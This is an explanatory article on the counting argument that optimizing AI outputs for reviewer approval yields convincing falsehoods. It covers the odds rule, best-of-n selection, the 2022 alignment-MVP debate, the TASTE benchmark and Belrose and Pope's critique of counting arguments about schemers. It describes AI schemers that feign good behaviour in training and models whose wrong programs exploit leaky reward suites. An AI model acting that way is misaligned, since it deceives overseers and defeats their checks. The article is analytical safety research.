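# Counting arguments about convincing falsehoods among possible AI outputs

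## The argument and the quantities it depends on

The counting argument about convincing falsehoods is an AI safety argument about what happens when people choose an AI system's outputs by whether they look right. It claims that on a hard task, far more outputs look correct to a limited judge than are correct, so a system that searches for outputs the judge accepts will mostly find errors. Programs that mark language models' answers to mathematics problems can accept such errors when they compare an answer with a stored reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these programs' mistakes, describes a program that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or larger. If the right answer is 12,000, the program also gives full marks to 11,999 and 12,001, though nobody wrote those answers to deceive anyone.

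The argument runs as follows.

1. Among the outputs that a judge accepts, wrong ones vastly outnumber correct ones.
2. Optimization for acceptance does not favour the correct ones within that set.
3. So the output that the optimization finds is almost certainly wrong.

The argument for step 1 is that looking right and being right is a stricter requirement than looking right alone, and in a huge space of possible texts each added requirement tends to cut the number that qualify by an enormous factor. Commenters on the forum post *A minimal viable product for alignment* first put numbers on this in 2022. The argument for step 2 is that the judge is assumed to be unable to tell the accepted outputs apart, and so rewards them alike.

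Taken literally, step 2 is too weak to support the conclusion. An optimizer may be indifferent between two accepted outputs but start from a system that writes one a million times as often as the other. Step 3 follows only if the whole process is indifferent, including whatever generates the candidates.

The argument matters to people who hope to hand research or oversight to AI, because their plans depend on a judge approving work that the judge could not have produced and cannot fully check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that optimizing AI-written safety research for human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. They also warn that a developer could rely on this research to release a dangerous system.

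### The odds rule

The output space is all the texts, programs or answers that a system could produce for a given task. The judge is whatever decides whether an output is accepted: a person, a set of tests, another model or a proof checker, with limited time and ability. A convincing falsehood is a wrong output that the judge accepts, whether or not anything intended to deceive. Four rates then describe a generator and a judge working together:

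- the base rate, p: the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before any judging;
- the true-accept rate, t: the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts;
- the false-accept rate, f: the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts;
- the precision: the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

Follow a batch of outputs through the judge. Correct outputs make up a share p of the batch and the judge accepts a share t of them, so correct accepted outputs make up p × t. Wrong accepted outputs make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that an accepted output is correct:

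odds after judging = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The first factor is the odds that a generated output is correct, and the second measures how well the judge tells right from wrong. This is Bayes' theorem in odds form. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves it as a general law of checking and notes that a single check cannot multiply the odds by more than t/f, however the output was generated.

Suppose that 1% of a system's outputs are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones. Of 10,000 outputs, the judge accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. So 90 of the 585 accepted outputs are correct, a precision of about 15%, and the judge accepts more than five wrong outputs for every correct one. (The rule gives the same result, since 1/99 × 18 gives odds of 2 to 11.)

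With a false-accept rate of 1% in place of 5%, the precision rises to 48%, a sum that *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) uses to warn against trusting accepted reports in computer security. The precision for other values, with the true-accept rate held at 90%, is:

| Base rate | False-accept rate 5% | False-accept rate 1% | False-accept rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
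| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

The share of accepted outputs that are false depends as much on the base rate of correct outputs as on the judge. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern when human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had passed. The passing solution was more often wrong on problems where the model had needed many attempts to produce one. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) reach the same conclusion from theory in *NOVA*. In their model of AI-driven discovery, the easy discoveries are made first, so new valid results become rarer, and a false-accept rate that was once harmless eventually admits errors faster than discoveries.

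Sampling until an answer passes does not help either. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) considers a system that draws n samples and submits one at random from those the judge accepts. The chance that it submits a correct answer equals the precision times the chance that the judge accepts at least one sample, so drawing more samples cannot raise it above the precision. In the worked example, 100 samples contain a correct answer 63% of the time, but the system submits one only about 15% of the time.

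### Number, likelihood and selection pressure

The counting argument tends to conflate three questions: how many convincing falsehoods exist, how likely a given generator is to produce one, and how selection pressure changes that likelihood. Selection pressure here means how strongly sampling, search or training favours outputs that the judge scores highly.

The marking program shows that a count can differ greatly from a likelihood. With a reference of 12,000, the program accepts one right whole number and two wrong ones, so counting gives a precision of one third. But if a model got the sum right 90% of the time and missed by exactly one 1% of the time, about 99% of its accepted answers would be right. The count and the odds rule agree only if the generator draws every possible output with equal probability. Counting also requires a choice of unit. A correct proof that a mathematician could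 word in ten thousand ways can be counted as ten thousand texts or as one proof, and the ratio in step 1 may depend on that choice.

Likelihood depends on the generator, and so does the false-accept rate, because it is an average over the wrong outputs that the generator writes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge one another's answers on nine benchmarks. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers of their own or from their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. A false-accept rate measured on one model's wrong answers may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate on another's.

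Selection changes which of a generator's outputs survive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that three unrelated models were already writing the same characteristic wrong programs before any training. A test suite with gaps then selected those programs for reward, but the gaps did not create the errors.

One common form of selection, best-of-n, draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. Its strength can be measured in bits, each of which halves the set of candidates, so taking the best of 1,024 samples applies at most 10 bits of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that whether best-of-n finds a rare exploit depends on how often the generator writes it and how many samples are drawn. If a generator writes a convincing falsehood once in a million outputs, a batch of 100 samples has a one in 10,000 chance of containing it,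 and a batch of a million has a 63% chance. Falsehoods that the search doesn't reach don't affect the result, however many there are.

Strong selection can also go wrong when falsehoods are few. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score puts 60% weight on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature that the worst output has a lot of. The resulting scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The worst output is rare at first, but because it has the highest score, it appears more often as optimization gets stronger.

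Whether more selection helps or harms depends on the extremes of the judge's scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, take the case where the scores of correct and of wrong answers both follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy can rise with n at first and then fall, because in a large sample the very highest scores come from the group with the wider spread. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

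n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

where μ is the average score and σ the spread (the standard deviation) for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With averages one unit apart and spreads of 1 and 1.5, that happens at about 7 samples. If the wrong answers' spread is 1.25, it takes about 3,000. A small change in the judge moves the danger point a long way.

Real judges seem to fail in this way only sometimes. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 pairings of a task with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. In six of them, all involving writing code, the top-scoring eighth of answers was right less often than the average answer. Each pool held only 32 answers per question, so the result doesn't show what much heavier selection would do. According to the paper's theory, if the judge's errors are independent of quality but occasionally extreme, heavy selection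 eventually brings accuracy back to the base rate, which is the accuracy of picking an output at random, so how bad the outcome is depends on that rate.

### Two replies

One reply to the counting argument is that closer scrutiny reduces the number of errors that pass. This is an objection to step 1, the claim that wrong outputs vastly outnumber correct ones among those accepted, and in the odds rule it corresponds to a lower false-accept rate. Aksu shows that the effects of checks multiply when their errors are independent. In that case, adding a second judge like the one in the worked example raises the precision from 15% to 77%, and a third raises it to 98%. Adding judges helps less when they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs (correlated errors), and a second judge who always repeats the first adds nothing.

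Another way to make judging more accurate is to choose tasks that can be checked without relying on a fallible reader. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in August 2026, when it had AI agents work on correcting faults in other models' behaviour and used a benchmark to decide whether each fix worked. The benchmark may still not fully measure the fault. To make accepted outputs more reliable, scrutiny also has to improve faster than problems get harder. If the base rate of correct outputs and the false-accept rate both fall from 1% to 0.1%, the share of accepted outputs that are correct only changes from 48% to 47%, as the table shows.

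The other reply is that no real system searches its outputs uniformly. This is an objection to step 2, at least in the strong form that the conclusion needs. A language model has learned from human writing and produces some outputs far more often than others. If correct outputs are among the more frequent ones, their base rate can be reasonably high even when they make up a tiny fraction of all possible outputs.

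Training may then strengthen the lean towards correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a common training method which rewards only the final answer also raises the share of correct reasoning, provided that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for judges who make mistakes. In its model, training drives the share of wrong outputs towards zero whenever the true-accept rate exceeds the false-accept rate, and lets wrong outputs take over when it is lower. Otherwise, the error rates affect only the speed of training. Experiments that trained a small model to write Python with artificial errors in the reward showed the predicted switch. By this account, even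 the judge in the worked example, whose accepted outputs are 85% wrong at the start, would train a model towards correct answers, as long as the model produces some correct answers to reinforce.

The argument here depends heavily on treating all wrong outputs as equally likely to pass. In the same model, any kind of answer that earns more than the average reward becomes more common. A kind of wrong answer that passes every time would therefore replace correct answers that each pass nine times in ten. A false-accept rate of 5% could mean that every wrong answer passes one time in twenty, in which case training would end with correct answers, or that one wrong answer in twenty always passes, in which case it would end with convincing falsehoods.

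## A research proposal that looks right to its reviewer

The numbers in the counting argument come from an April 2022 discussion of whether AI could take over some of the work of making AI safe. Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at OpenAI, had published a post in favour of building an "alignment MVP" (minimal viable product), an AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help people align its more capable successors. People would then not have to find a complete solution by themselves.

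The plan relies on reviewers' judgement. Leike wrote that he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to come up with one. He asked readers to imagine the best of 100 ideas sampled from a future language model, then the best of a million. If people can recognise a good proposal, perhaps with help from AI they trust, training a model on their judgements might be enough to make the model useful.

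A commenter objected that optimizing for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. The reply was that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognise good work far more easily than they produce it. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and alignment research probably lies somewhere in between. A more specific objection followed, that checking is easy only where a field has exact definitions of what it studies, and that alignment research doesn't yet have them.

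### Counting strings and counting documents

One commenter put the worry into numbers by supposing the following:

- there are 2^10,000 strings of 10,000 bits (each about 200 words of plain text);
- 2^1,000 of them are coherent English;
- 2^200 of those are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer;
- 2^100 are correct, and would lead to an aligned AI.

A system that picks uniformly at random from the 2^200 promising proposals then has one chance in 2^100, or about 10^30, of picking a correct one. It needs 100 more bits of selection for correctness. Selecting further for appearance cannot provide them, because all of these proposals already look promising.

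The commenter left open the possibility that AI research could succeed. Alignment researchers who care about the truth reach only a tiny fraction of the 2^200 persuasive ideas, and the commenter thought that most of the ideas they reach are correct. A system that worked the way they do would be good enough. The estimate is therefore best read as showing how much the generator has to contribute.

Leike's example shows how large that contribution is. A reviewer who picks the best of a million ideas applies at most 20 bits of selection. In the commenter's numbers, getting from coherent English to a promising proposal takes 800 bits, so a model that offers promising proposals in a batch of a million must have got nearly all of those bits from training. Whether training also supplies the last 100 bits, which separate promising proposals from correct ones, depends on the model and can't be determined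 from the sizes of the sets.

Another commenter reached the same conclusion from the general argument that each added requirement reduces the number of qualifying outputs. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator. Those that actually are good must meet an additional complex requirement, so the commenter expected exponentially fewer of them. The commenter thought that giving the evaluator some assistance would make little difference.

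### The replies

The first reply was that the argument applies just as well to people. If it were sound, almost everything a person wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and bad. The commenter thought this was only partly true, and suggested that a better way to estimate the risk is to imagine delegating the work to capable people with no conscience and ask how often they would get away with bad work.

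The document count implies that, for any evaluator who is not nearly perfect, far more possible documents look good than are good. A defender of Leike's plan found this obviously wrong, because whether delegating alignment research is easier than doing it surely depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment. Both sides agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement.

The defender also replied that the length of the evaluation matters. Fooling the reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work in a short evaluation, but the defender expected good work to quickly become easier in a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes.

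Critics of the plan replied that people who write their own proposals can observe the process that produced them, and may trust that process even when they could not trust the document alone. They can also show the process to others, and a whole train of thought is harder to fake than its result. The critics added that an AI's thinking may be so unlike a person's that a readable but false account of it is easier to produce than a true one.

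One reply was that more time for scrutiny helps, but perhaps not enough. A commenter guessed that 2^300 ideas, right or wrong, might persuade the reviewers in a training loop, 2^250 might persuade an expert who thought for a day, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 ideas are correct, five years of thought would still leave about 10^15 persuasive ideas for each correct one. Each reduction by a factor of 2^50 takes 30 to 60 times as long as the one before, and at 60 times the next would take about three centuries. These numbers weren't measured, and they illustrate only that the set of persuasive ideas can shrink enormously and still be far too large for someone picking at random to have a realistic chance of finding a correct one.

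Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought it unlikely that people could, in general, tell all the good proposals from the bad, or at least never accept a bad one, though they might manage this with the first systems able to do useful alignment research. He was more optimistic about the weaker claim that people assisted by AI are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

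In explaining the strong claim, Leike noted that precision matters much more than recall (another name for the true-accept rate). Rejecting good proposals uses more computing time, because the system has to write more of them, but accepting bad ones defeats the purpose of the review. The odds rule supports this. Suppose that 1% of a system's proposals are correct, and that a severe reviewer accepts 1% of the correct ones and 0.001% of the wrong ones. Out of ten million proposals, the reviewer accepts 1,000 correct ones and 99 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. But someone has to read about 9,000 proposals for each one accepted. More computing power can produce the extra proposals, but it can handle the extra reading only if an AI does most of it.

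### The dispute over cryptography

Leike had a further argument for relying on reviewers. If people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, then good proposals written by people will also fail to win acceptance, so everyone needs evaluation to work. A commenter feared the opposite problem, that people accept proposals too easily. Informal arguments with hidden flaws often convince them, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. Another pointed out that proposals written by people contain honest mistakes, but nobody is likely to have selected them for looking safe while being unsafe. (A model that merely imitated existing research would avoid this added danger too, as someone else noted.)

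Both sides used cryptography as evidence. Leike's defender had no doubt that recognising a good encryption system is easier than designing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than inventing it. The person who replied pointed to AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is widely considered secure. Cryptographers had spent decades learning what attacks a good cipher must withstand, and designing AES once they knew this may have taken a tenth as much effort. They had still not fully learned to recognise a good cipher, because nobody could prove AES secure.

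These two positions are compatible. An expert can check a new cipher fairly easily today because cryptographers learned from many earlier ciphers that were broken. An estimate of the reviewer's ability therefore has to include how much failure the field has already seen and understood. Alignment research has a much shorter record of such failures, and the commenter who raised AES thought philosophy was the closer comparison.

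### How much a second requirement removes

All the exponents in the bit-string estimate are invented, and its conclusion depends on the gap between the last two. If there were 2^199 correct proposals instead of 2^100, half of the promising ones would be correct.

The document version avoids invented numbers by relying on a general rule about adding requirements. But a second requirement shrinks a set only to the extent that the first doesn't already imply it. Among whole numbers that end in 0, requiring divisibility by 3 removes two thirds, while requiring divisibility by 5 removes none, because all of them are already divisible by 5. The relation between "looks right to this reviewer" and "is right" could be like either case, or anything in between. The better the reviewer, the more the first implies the second. Applying the rule therefore assumes a poor reviewer, so it can't show that a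 better one would make little difference.

The rule has some basis. A long proposal or proof contains many details, and any detail the reviewer does not check can be right or wrong without affecting the verdict. With 50 unchecked details, there are 2^50 versions that the reviewer cannot tell apart. The number of convincing falsehoods therefore grows exponentially with the number of unchecked details.

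### A proof with a hundred signs

A small model with made-up figures illustrates how the number of convincing falsehoods changes with the reviewer's care, and how little we may learn from that number about the accepted work. Nobody in the 2022 exchange proposed this model.

Take a proof with 100 places where a plus or minus sign can be wrong. There are 2^100 versions of it, and only one is correct. The judge always accepts the correct version, and catches each wrong sign with probability q, independently of the others. A version with k wrong signs passes if the judge misses all k, which has probability (1 − q)^k. Adding this up over all the wrong versions gives the number expected to pass:

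(2 − q)^100 − 1

The formula works because each place contributes 1 for the right sign and 1 − q for a wrong sign that the reviewer misses, for a total of 2 − q. Multiplying these totals over the 100 places counts every version that passes, and subtracting 1 removes the correct one.

A judge who catches nine errors in ten (q = 0.9) passes about 13,780 wrong versions for each correct proof. At q = 0.99 the number falls to 1.7, and at q = 0.999 to 0.1. So in this case, helping the reviewer catch more errors greatly reduces the number of convincing falsehoods, even if the reviewer still misses some errors.

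Now suppose someone writes the proof and gets each sign wrong 1% of the time. Then 37% of the proofs are correct. With q = 0.9, the judge accepts 40.5% of all proofs, so about 9.6% of the accepted ones are wrong. The judge would still accept an expected 13,780 of the possible wrong versions, but the writer hardly ever produces most of them.

The table gives the share of accepted proofs that are wrong, for writers and judges of different quality.

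| Writer's error rate per sign | Judge catches 90% | Judge catches 99% | Judge catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 67% | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 99.99% | 63% | 9.5% |

The bottom row is the counting argument. A writer who tosses a coin for each sign is equally likely to produce any of the 2^100 versions, so the count determines the outcome. For writers who seldom err, the share of wrong proofs depends roughly on the writer's error rate multiplied by the judge's miss rate. Making the writer ten times more reliable therefore helps about as much as making the judge ten times more careful.

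If the proof also has one place that the judge never checks, the number of versions that pass doubles, and half of them have the wrong sign there. Even if the judge catches every error in the other 100 places, one correct and one wrong version still pass. The share of accepted proofs that are right then depends on how often the writer gets the unchecked sign wrong. If the writer gets it wrong 1% of the time, 99% of accepted proofs are right. At 50%, half are right. If the writer has a firm misconception about that sign and gets it wrong 99% of the time, 1% are right.

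If the judge leaves ten places in a proof unchecked, and each can be right or wrong, 1,024 times as many versions pass. But a writer who errs 1% of the time at each place spoils only about 10% of otherwise correct proofs. A single unchecked place where the writer is reliably wrong can do more damage than this thousandfold increase in convincing falsehoods.

In real proofs and proposals, a wrong sign early on often produces an absurd result later, which makes it easier to catch than in the model. But real errors are not independent, and a reviewer may overlook the same details that the writer found difficult. In the model, the writer also makes mistakes only by accident. A writer who wanted to get one wrong sign past the judge would have a 10% chance at q = 0.9, and with ten attempts the chance that at least one gets through is 65%.

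### Whether checking is easier than doing

The case of a deliberate error is part of a wider dispute about whether judging work is easier than producing it. Computer scientists often start from NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. The forum post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that this intuition is based on problems selected for being easy to check. As an example outside NP, it notes that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

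A critic of the post replied that most people take the intuition from ordinary life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often expose a fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took. If a program is too obscure for a customer to tell whether it will stop, the customer can send it back and ask for another. In the sign model, this means refusing any proof whose signs are hard to read. A judge who does this rejects a lot of good work for the sake of precision, which is the trade-off Leike had described.

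The response was that reviewing looks easy because reviewers aren't expected to catch everything. If missing an error carried a death sentence, few people would feel competent to review a paper. The critic answered that nobody would write a paper either if making an error carried the same penalty. Security is a harder case, because writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure. The verifier has to rule out every possible attack, and an adversary can look for a program that fools both the verifier and the customer who decides what to send back.

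The critic accepted that arbitrary software is hard to check, and said this is because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to search everywhere. Confirming a flaw is much easier once someone has pointed it out, and AI systems could point flaws out. As evidence, the critic mentioned a contest for programs that look innocent but secretly misbehave. Laypeople could recognise the tricks in several entries fairly quickly once shown where to look. The critic asked for examples of attacks that stay hard to recognise even after someone points them out.

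Nobody in the discussion produced a clear example. The post's defender considered this weak evidence because people would mostly miss such examples even if they were common, and suggested that unreliable juries may show ordinary people failing to follow a lawyer's correct objection. Another participant doubted that, since juries can also go wrong by misunderstanding or ignoring their instructions. The critic's best suggestion was to look at fields where the truth eventually becomes known, such as security, where someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in.

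An objection that seems more serious is that people can improve a proposal by fixing each flaw an AI points out, but they never learn that no flaws are left. In the sign model, a helper who finds errors raises q where the helper looks, but places that neither the helper nor the judge examines stay as dangerous as before. So although flaws are easy to confirm, accepting a proposal as safe requires a belief about the flaws nobody has found.

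How much certainty people need depends on what they are delegating. The critic argued that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is exactly what people need to delegate work. That is plausible when one source produces many pieces of work and a single discovered fraud discredits the rest. A meaningful chance of detection helps less with a single decision to release a dangerous system, where the first undetected error may be the one that matters.

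### How well researchers and models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Baig and colleagues built the test from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that could have motivated these proposals, then write 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering, mostly by the model itself, left three proposals for each of 45 questions.

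Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored these proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores. Before the discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% after the discussion, counting only judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence.

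The causes of disagreement suggest that longer scrutiny could help only partly. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. More time and better information should remove most such errors. But 21% of disagreements came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 23% from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. Rereading a proposal does not settle whether its technique will work on a future system.

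For the final test, the team kept only pairs where a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, so the 77% applies to fairly clear cases. A stricter estimate is 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. For an ordinary pair of plausible proposals, the 53% may better reflect how reliable one reader's opinion is after a few minutes.

The labels also record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would work. A proposal that impressed every researcher but would have failed counts as the right answer, so *TASTE* cannot detect a convincing falsehood of the kind at issue in 2022. It measures whether a model could stand in for a human reviewer, without testing how good the human reviewer is.

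Models do poorly by that measure. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and guessing could account for the scores of the other 18 models. Even the top score could be due to chance, because the best of 19 models guessing independently on 92 pairs would be expected to get about 60%. But other results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers let it reason for longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions.

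If those figures come from the same runs, Fable 5 was right on only about four of the 18 remaining pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. On these pairs, the models seem to have favoured the proposal that better fitted the question as asked, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to focus on this. The models did 17 percentage points better on these pairs when the question was removed. A judge like this does worse than chance on part of its task, and using its verdicts to select more strictly would make the selected proposals worse.

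In the bit-string estimate, choosing the better of two proposals 77% of the time multiplies the odds by about 3.3, which is less than two bits of selection. A 60% success rate gives just over half a bit. Closing a 100-bit gap would take about 57 judgements as good as the researchers', all with independent errors, and even then the selection would favour what researchers prefer.

A reader of the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. This objection is directly relevant to the 2022 exchange, because Leike's defender had conceded that fooling a reviewer is easier in a short evaluation and had based the case on long evaluations with informed critics. *TASTE* tested short evaluations, and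 nobody has yet run a long one at a comparable scale.

Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but scored near chance on *TASTE*. The test has so few pairs that any score between about 40% and 60% is consistent with guessing, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers.

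A stricter judge might still be useful if it rejected bad proposals at a higher rate than good ones. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* on 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. With an ordinary prompt, an older model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, accepted every sound proposal and 94.6% of the unsound ones. With a stricter prompt, it accepted 74.4% of the sound proposals and 44.4% of the unsound ones. Its approval then multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by 1.7, up from 1.06. That is still far weaker evidence than approval from the severe reviewer in Leike's trade, which multiplied the odds by 1,000.

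Human reviewers still seem able to judge AI-written proposals. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers rated AI proposals lower on average than published papers. They also expected the least success from proposals that matched nothing in the human research record, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than opportunities people had overlooked. But the ratings overlapped widely. In one case, reviewers rated a published 2026 paper below two AI-written proposals and also mistook the paper for an AI's work.

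*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes giving AI systems, even untrusted ones, the safety research that depends less on this kind of judgement. They would work on tasks with a numerical result that anyone can check, such as making a model harder to trick into breaking its rules. People would still choose what to measure and handle questions such as whether a safety technique will keep working in smarter models. A wrong proposal on those questions can look right to its reviewer for years before anyone finds the error.

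## Neural networks that were expected to overfit

People can find out whether a neural network has learned its task by testing it on data it has never seen. This is much faster than finding out whether a research proposal was right, which may take years. Large networks mostly pass such tests, although before the rise of deep learning many researchers expected them to fail, based on what amounts to a counting argument.

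A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and their values determine which function it computes from inputs to outputs. Training searches for values that give the right answers on a set of examples, so fitting the examples corresponds to convincing the judge. A function that fits them generalizes if it also works on new data and overfits if it doesn't. A function that overfits is the counterpart of a convincing falsehood.

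Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, used the success of these networks to challenge a counting argument about what AI systems want. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed the worry that training might produce schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. According to the argument, a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, so other things equal, we should expect a schemer.

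Belrose and Pope answered with a parody in which we should expect neural networks to overfit because there are more ways to overfit than to generalize. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new data.

Their example is adding two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of these functions perfectly fit a training set of 992 problems. A function picked at random from those that fit has roughly a one in 10^185,000,000 chance of getting more than half of the other problems right. Yet trained networks do generalize to new addition problems.

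The parody also predicts that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can compute more functions. In practice, wider networks usually generalize better.

Networks can also learn the bad functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained some to do this by rewarding them for failing on data outside the training set. These networks got almost every training example right but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% on new data, even though many of the bad parameter settings lay close to the one it found.

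### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is the step from "more numerous" to "more likely". That step relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. They object that the resulting probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

One of the paradoxes they cite concerns a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that the next cube has sides shorter than half a metre is 1/2 if every length is equally likely, but 1/8 if every volume is equally likely, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no reason to prefer either answer. Coins and dice seem to support the principle only because people make them to land on each side equally often.

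The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle only to whatever explains the rest. If a worker sets the cube machine by length, we should spread our probability evenly over lengths. Belrose and Pope reject this view and add that it would help the argument about schemers only if an AI's goals were more basic than its behaviour. They think an AI learns many habits suited to different situations, and that people may then describe some of these habits as a goal.

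They conclude that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems much too confident. They give some brief reasons to think that training disfavours schemers, but refuting an argument for a conclusion doesn't make the conclusion improbable.

### Functions, programs and parameter settings

A network small enough for every parameter setting to be counted shows why the overfitting argument goes wrong. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. Each of the three parameters w1, w2 and b can be −1, 0 or 1, so there are 27 settings. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and the training data consist of the two cases in which x1 is 0.

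The other two cases remain open, so four functions fit the data, and one of them is right. Fifteen settings fit the data. Twelve of them compute the right function, and only one setting computes each of the three wrong functions. A random choice is therefore right 25% of the time among the functions and 80% of the time among the settings.

Simplicity bias is a learner's tendency towards simple functions. This bias helps only if the right rule is simple. Suppose the right rule were to output 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The training data would be the same, but only one of the 15 settings would be right.

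| Right rule | Fitting functions that are right | Fitting settings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Output 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

One commenter made a similar point by treating a network as a program that fills one megabyte, or 8 million bits. A program that stores the training answers in a table might use half of this space and fill the other 4 million bits with anything, so there are 2^4,000,000 such programs. A simple correct algorithm might need only a kilobyte, leaving 7,992,000 bits for meaningless comments, so there are 2^7,992,000 correct programs. If the table programs all behave differently on new data, they compute 2^4,000,000 different wrong functions, but programs that compute the one right function still outnumber them by a factor of 2^3,992,000.

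Texts raise the same problem, since an answer that can be worded in many ways is one meaning but many strings.

The odds rule shows what matters in place of the number of functions. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) analyses learning by random guessing in terms of the probability that a random guess matches the right function. This probability is the base rate, p. The training set accepts every right function, and it accepts a function that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, where n is the number of random examples. Averaged over possible training sets, the odds of a right function against one at least that wrong are therefore

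odds after training ≥ p/(1 − p) × 1/(1 − ε)^n

If one random setting in a million is right, 175 examples are enough to make the odds about 100 to 1 against a function that errs on at least 10% of inputs. The formula doesn't include the total number of functions, which matters only if all functions are equally likely, because then p is one divided by that number. For the addition problems, p would then be so small that even ruling out functions that err half the time would take more than a billion examples, but only 100 million exist.

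### Random guessing and gradient descent

A trained network could do better than a random function because most of the parameter settings that fit the examples compute good functions, or because the training method finds settings that are better than most. The standard method, gradient descent, changes the parameters in many small steps that reduce the error on the examples.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tried to separate these explanations by replacing gradient descent with guess-and-check. They repeatedly drew all the parameters at random until a network got every training example right. With few training examples, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. This supported the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that do well on new data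 take up much more space than those that do badly.

The network's design seems to matter. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that networks with random parameters compute simple functions, and that the guess-and-check result disappears in a network designed to lack this bias toward simplicity.

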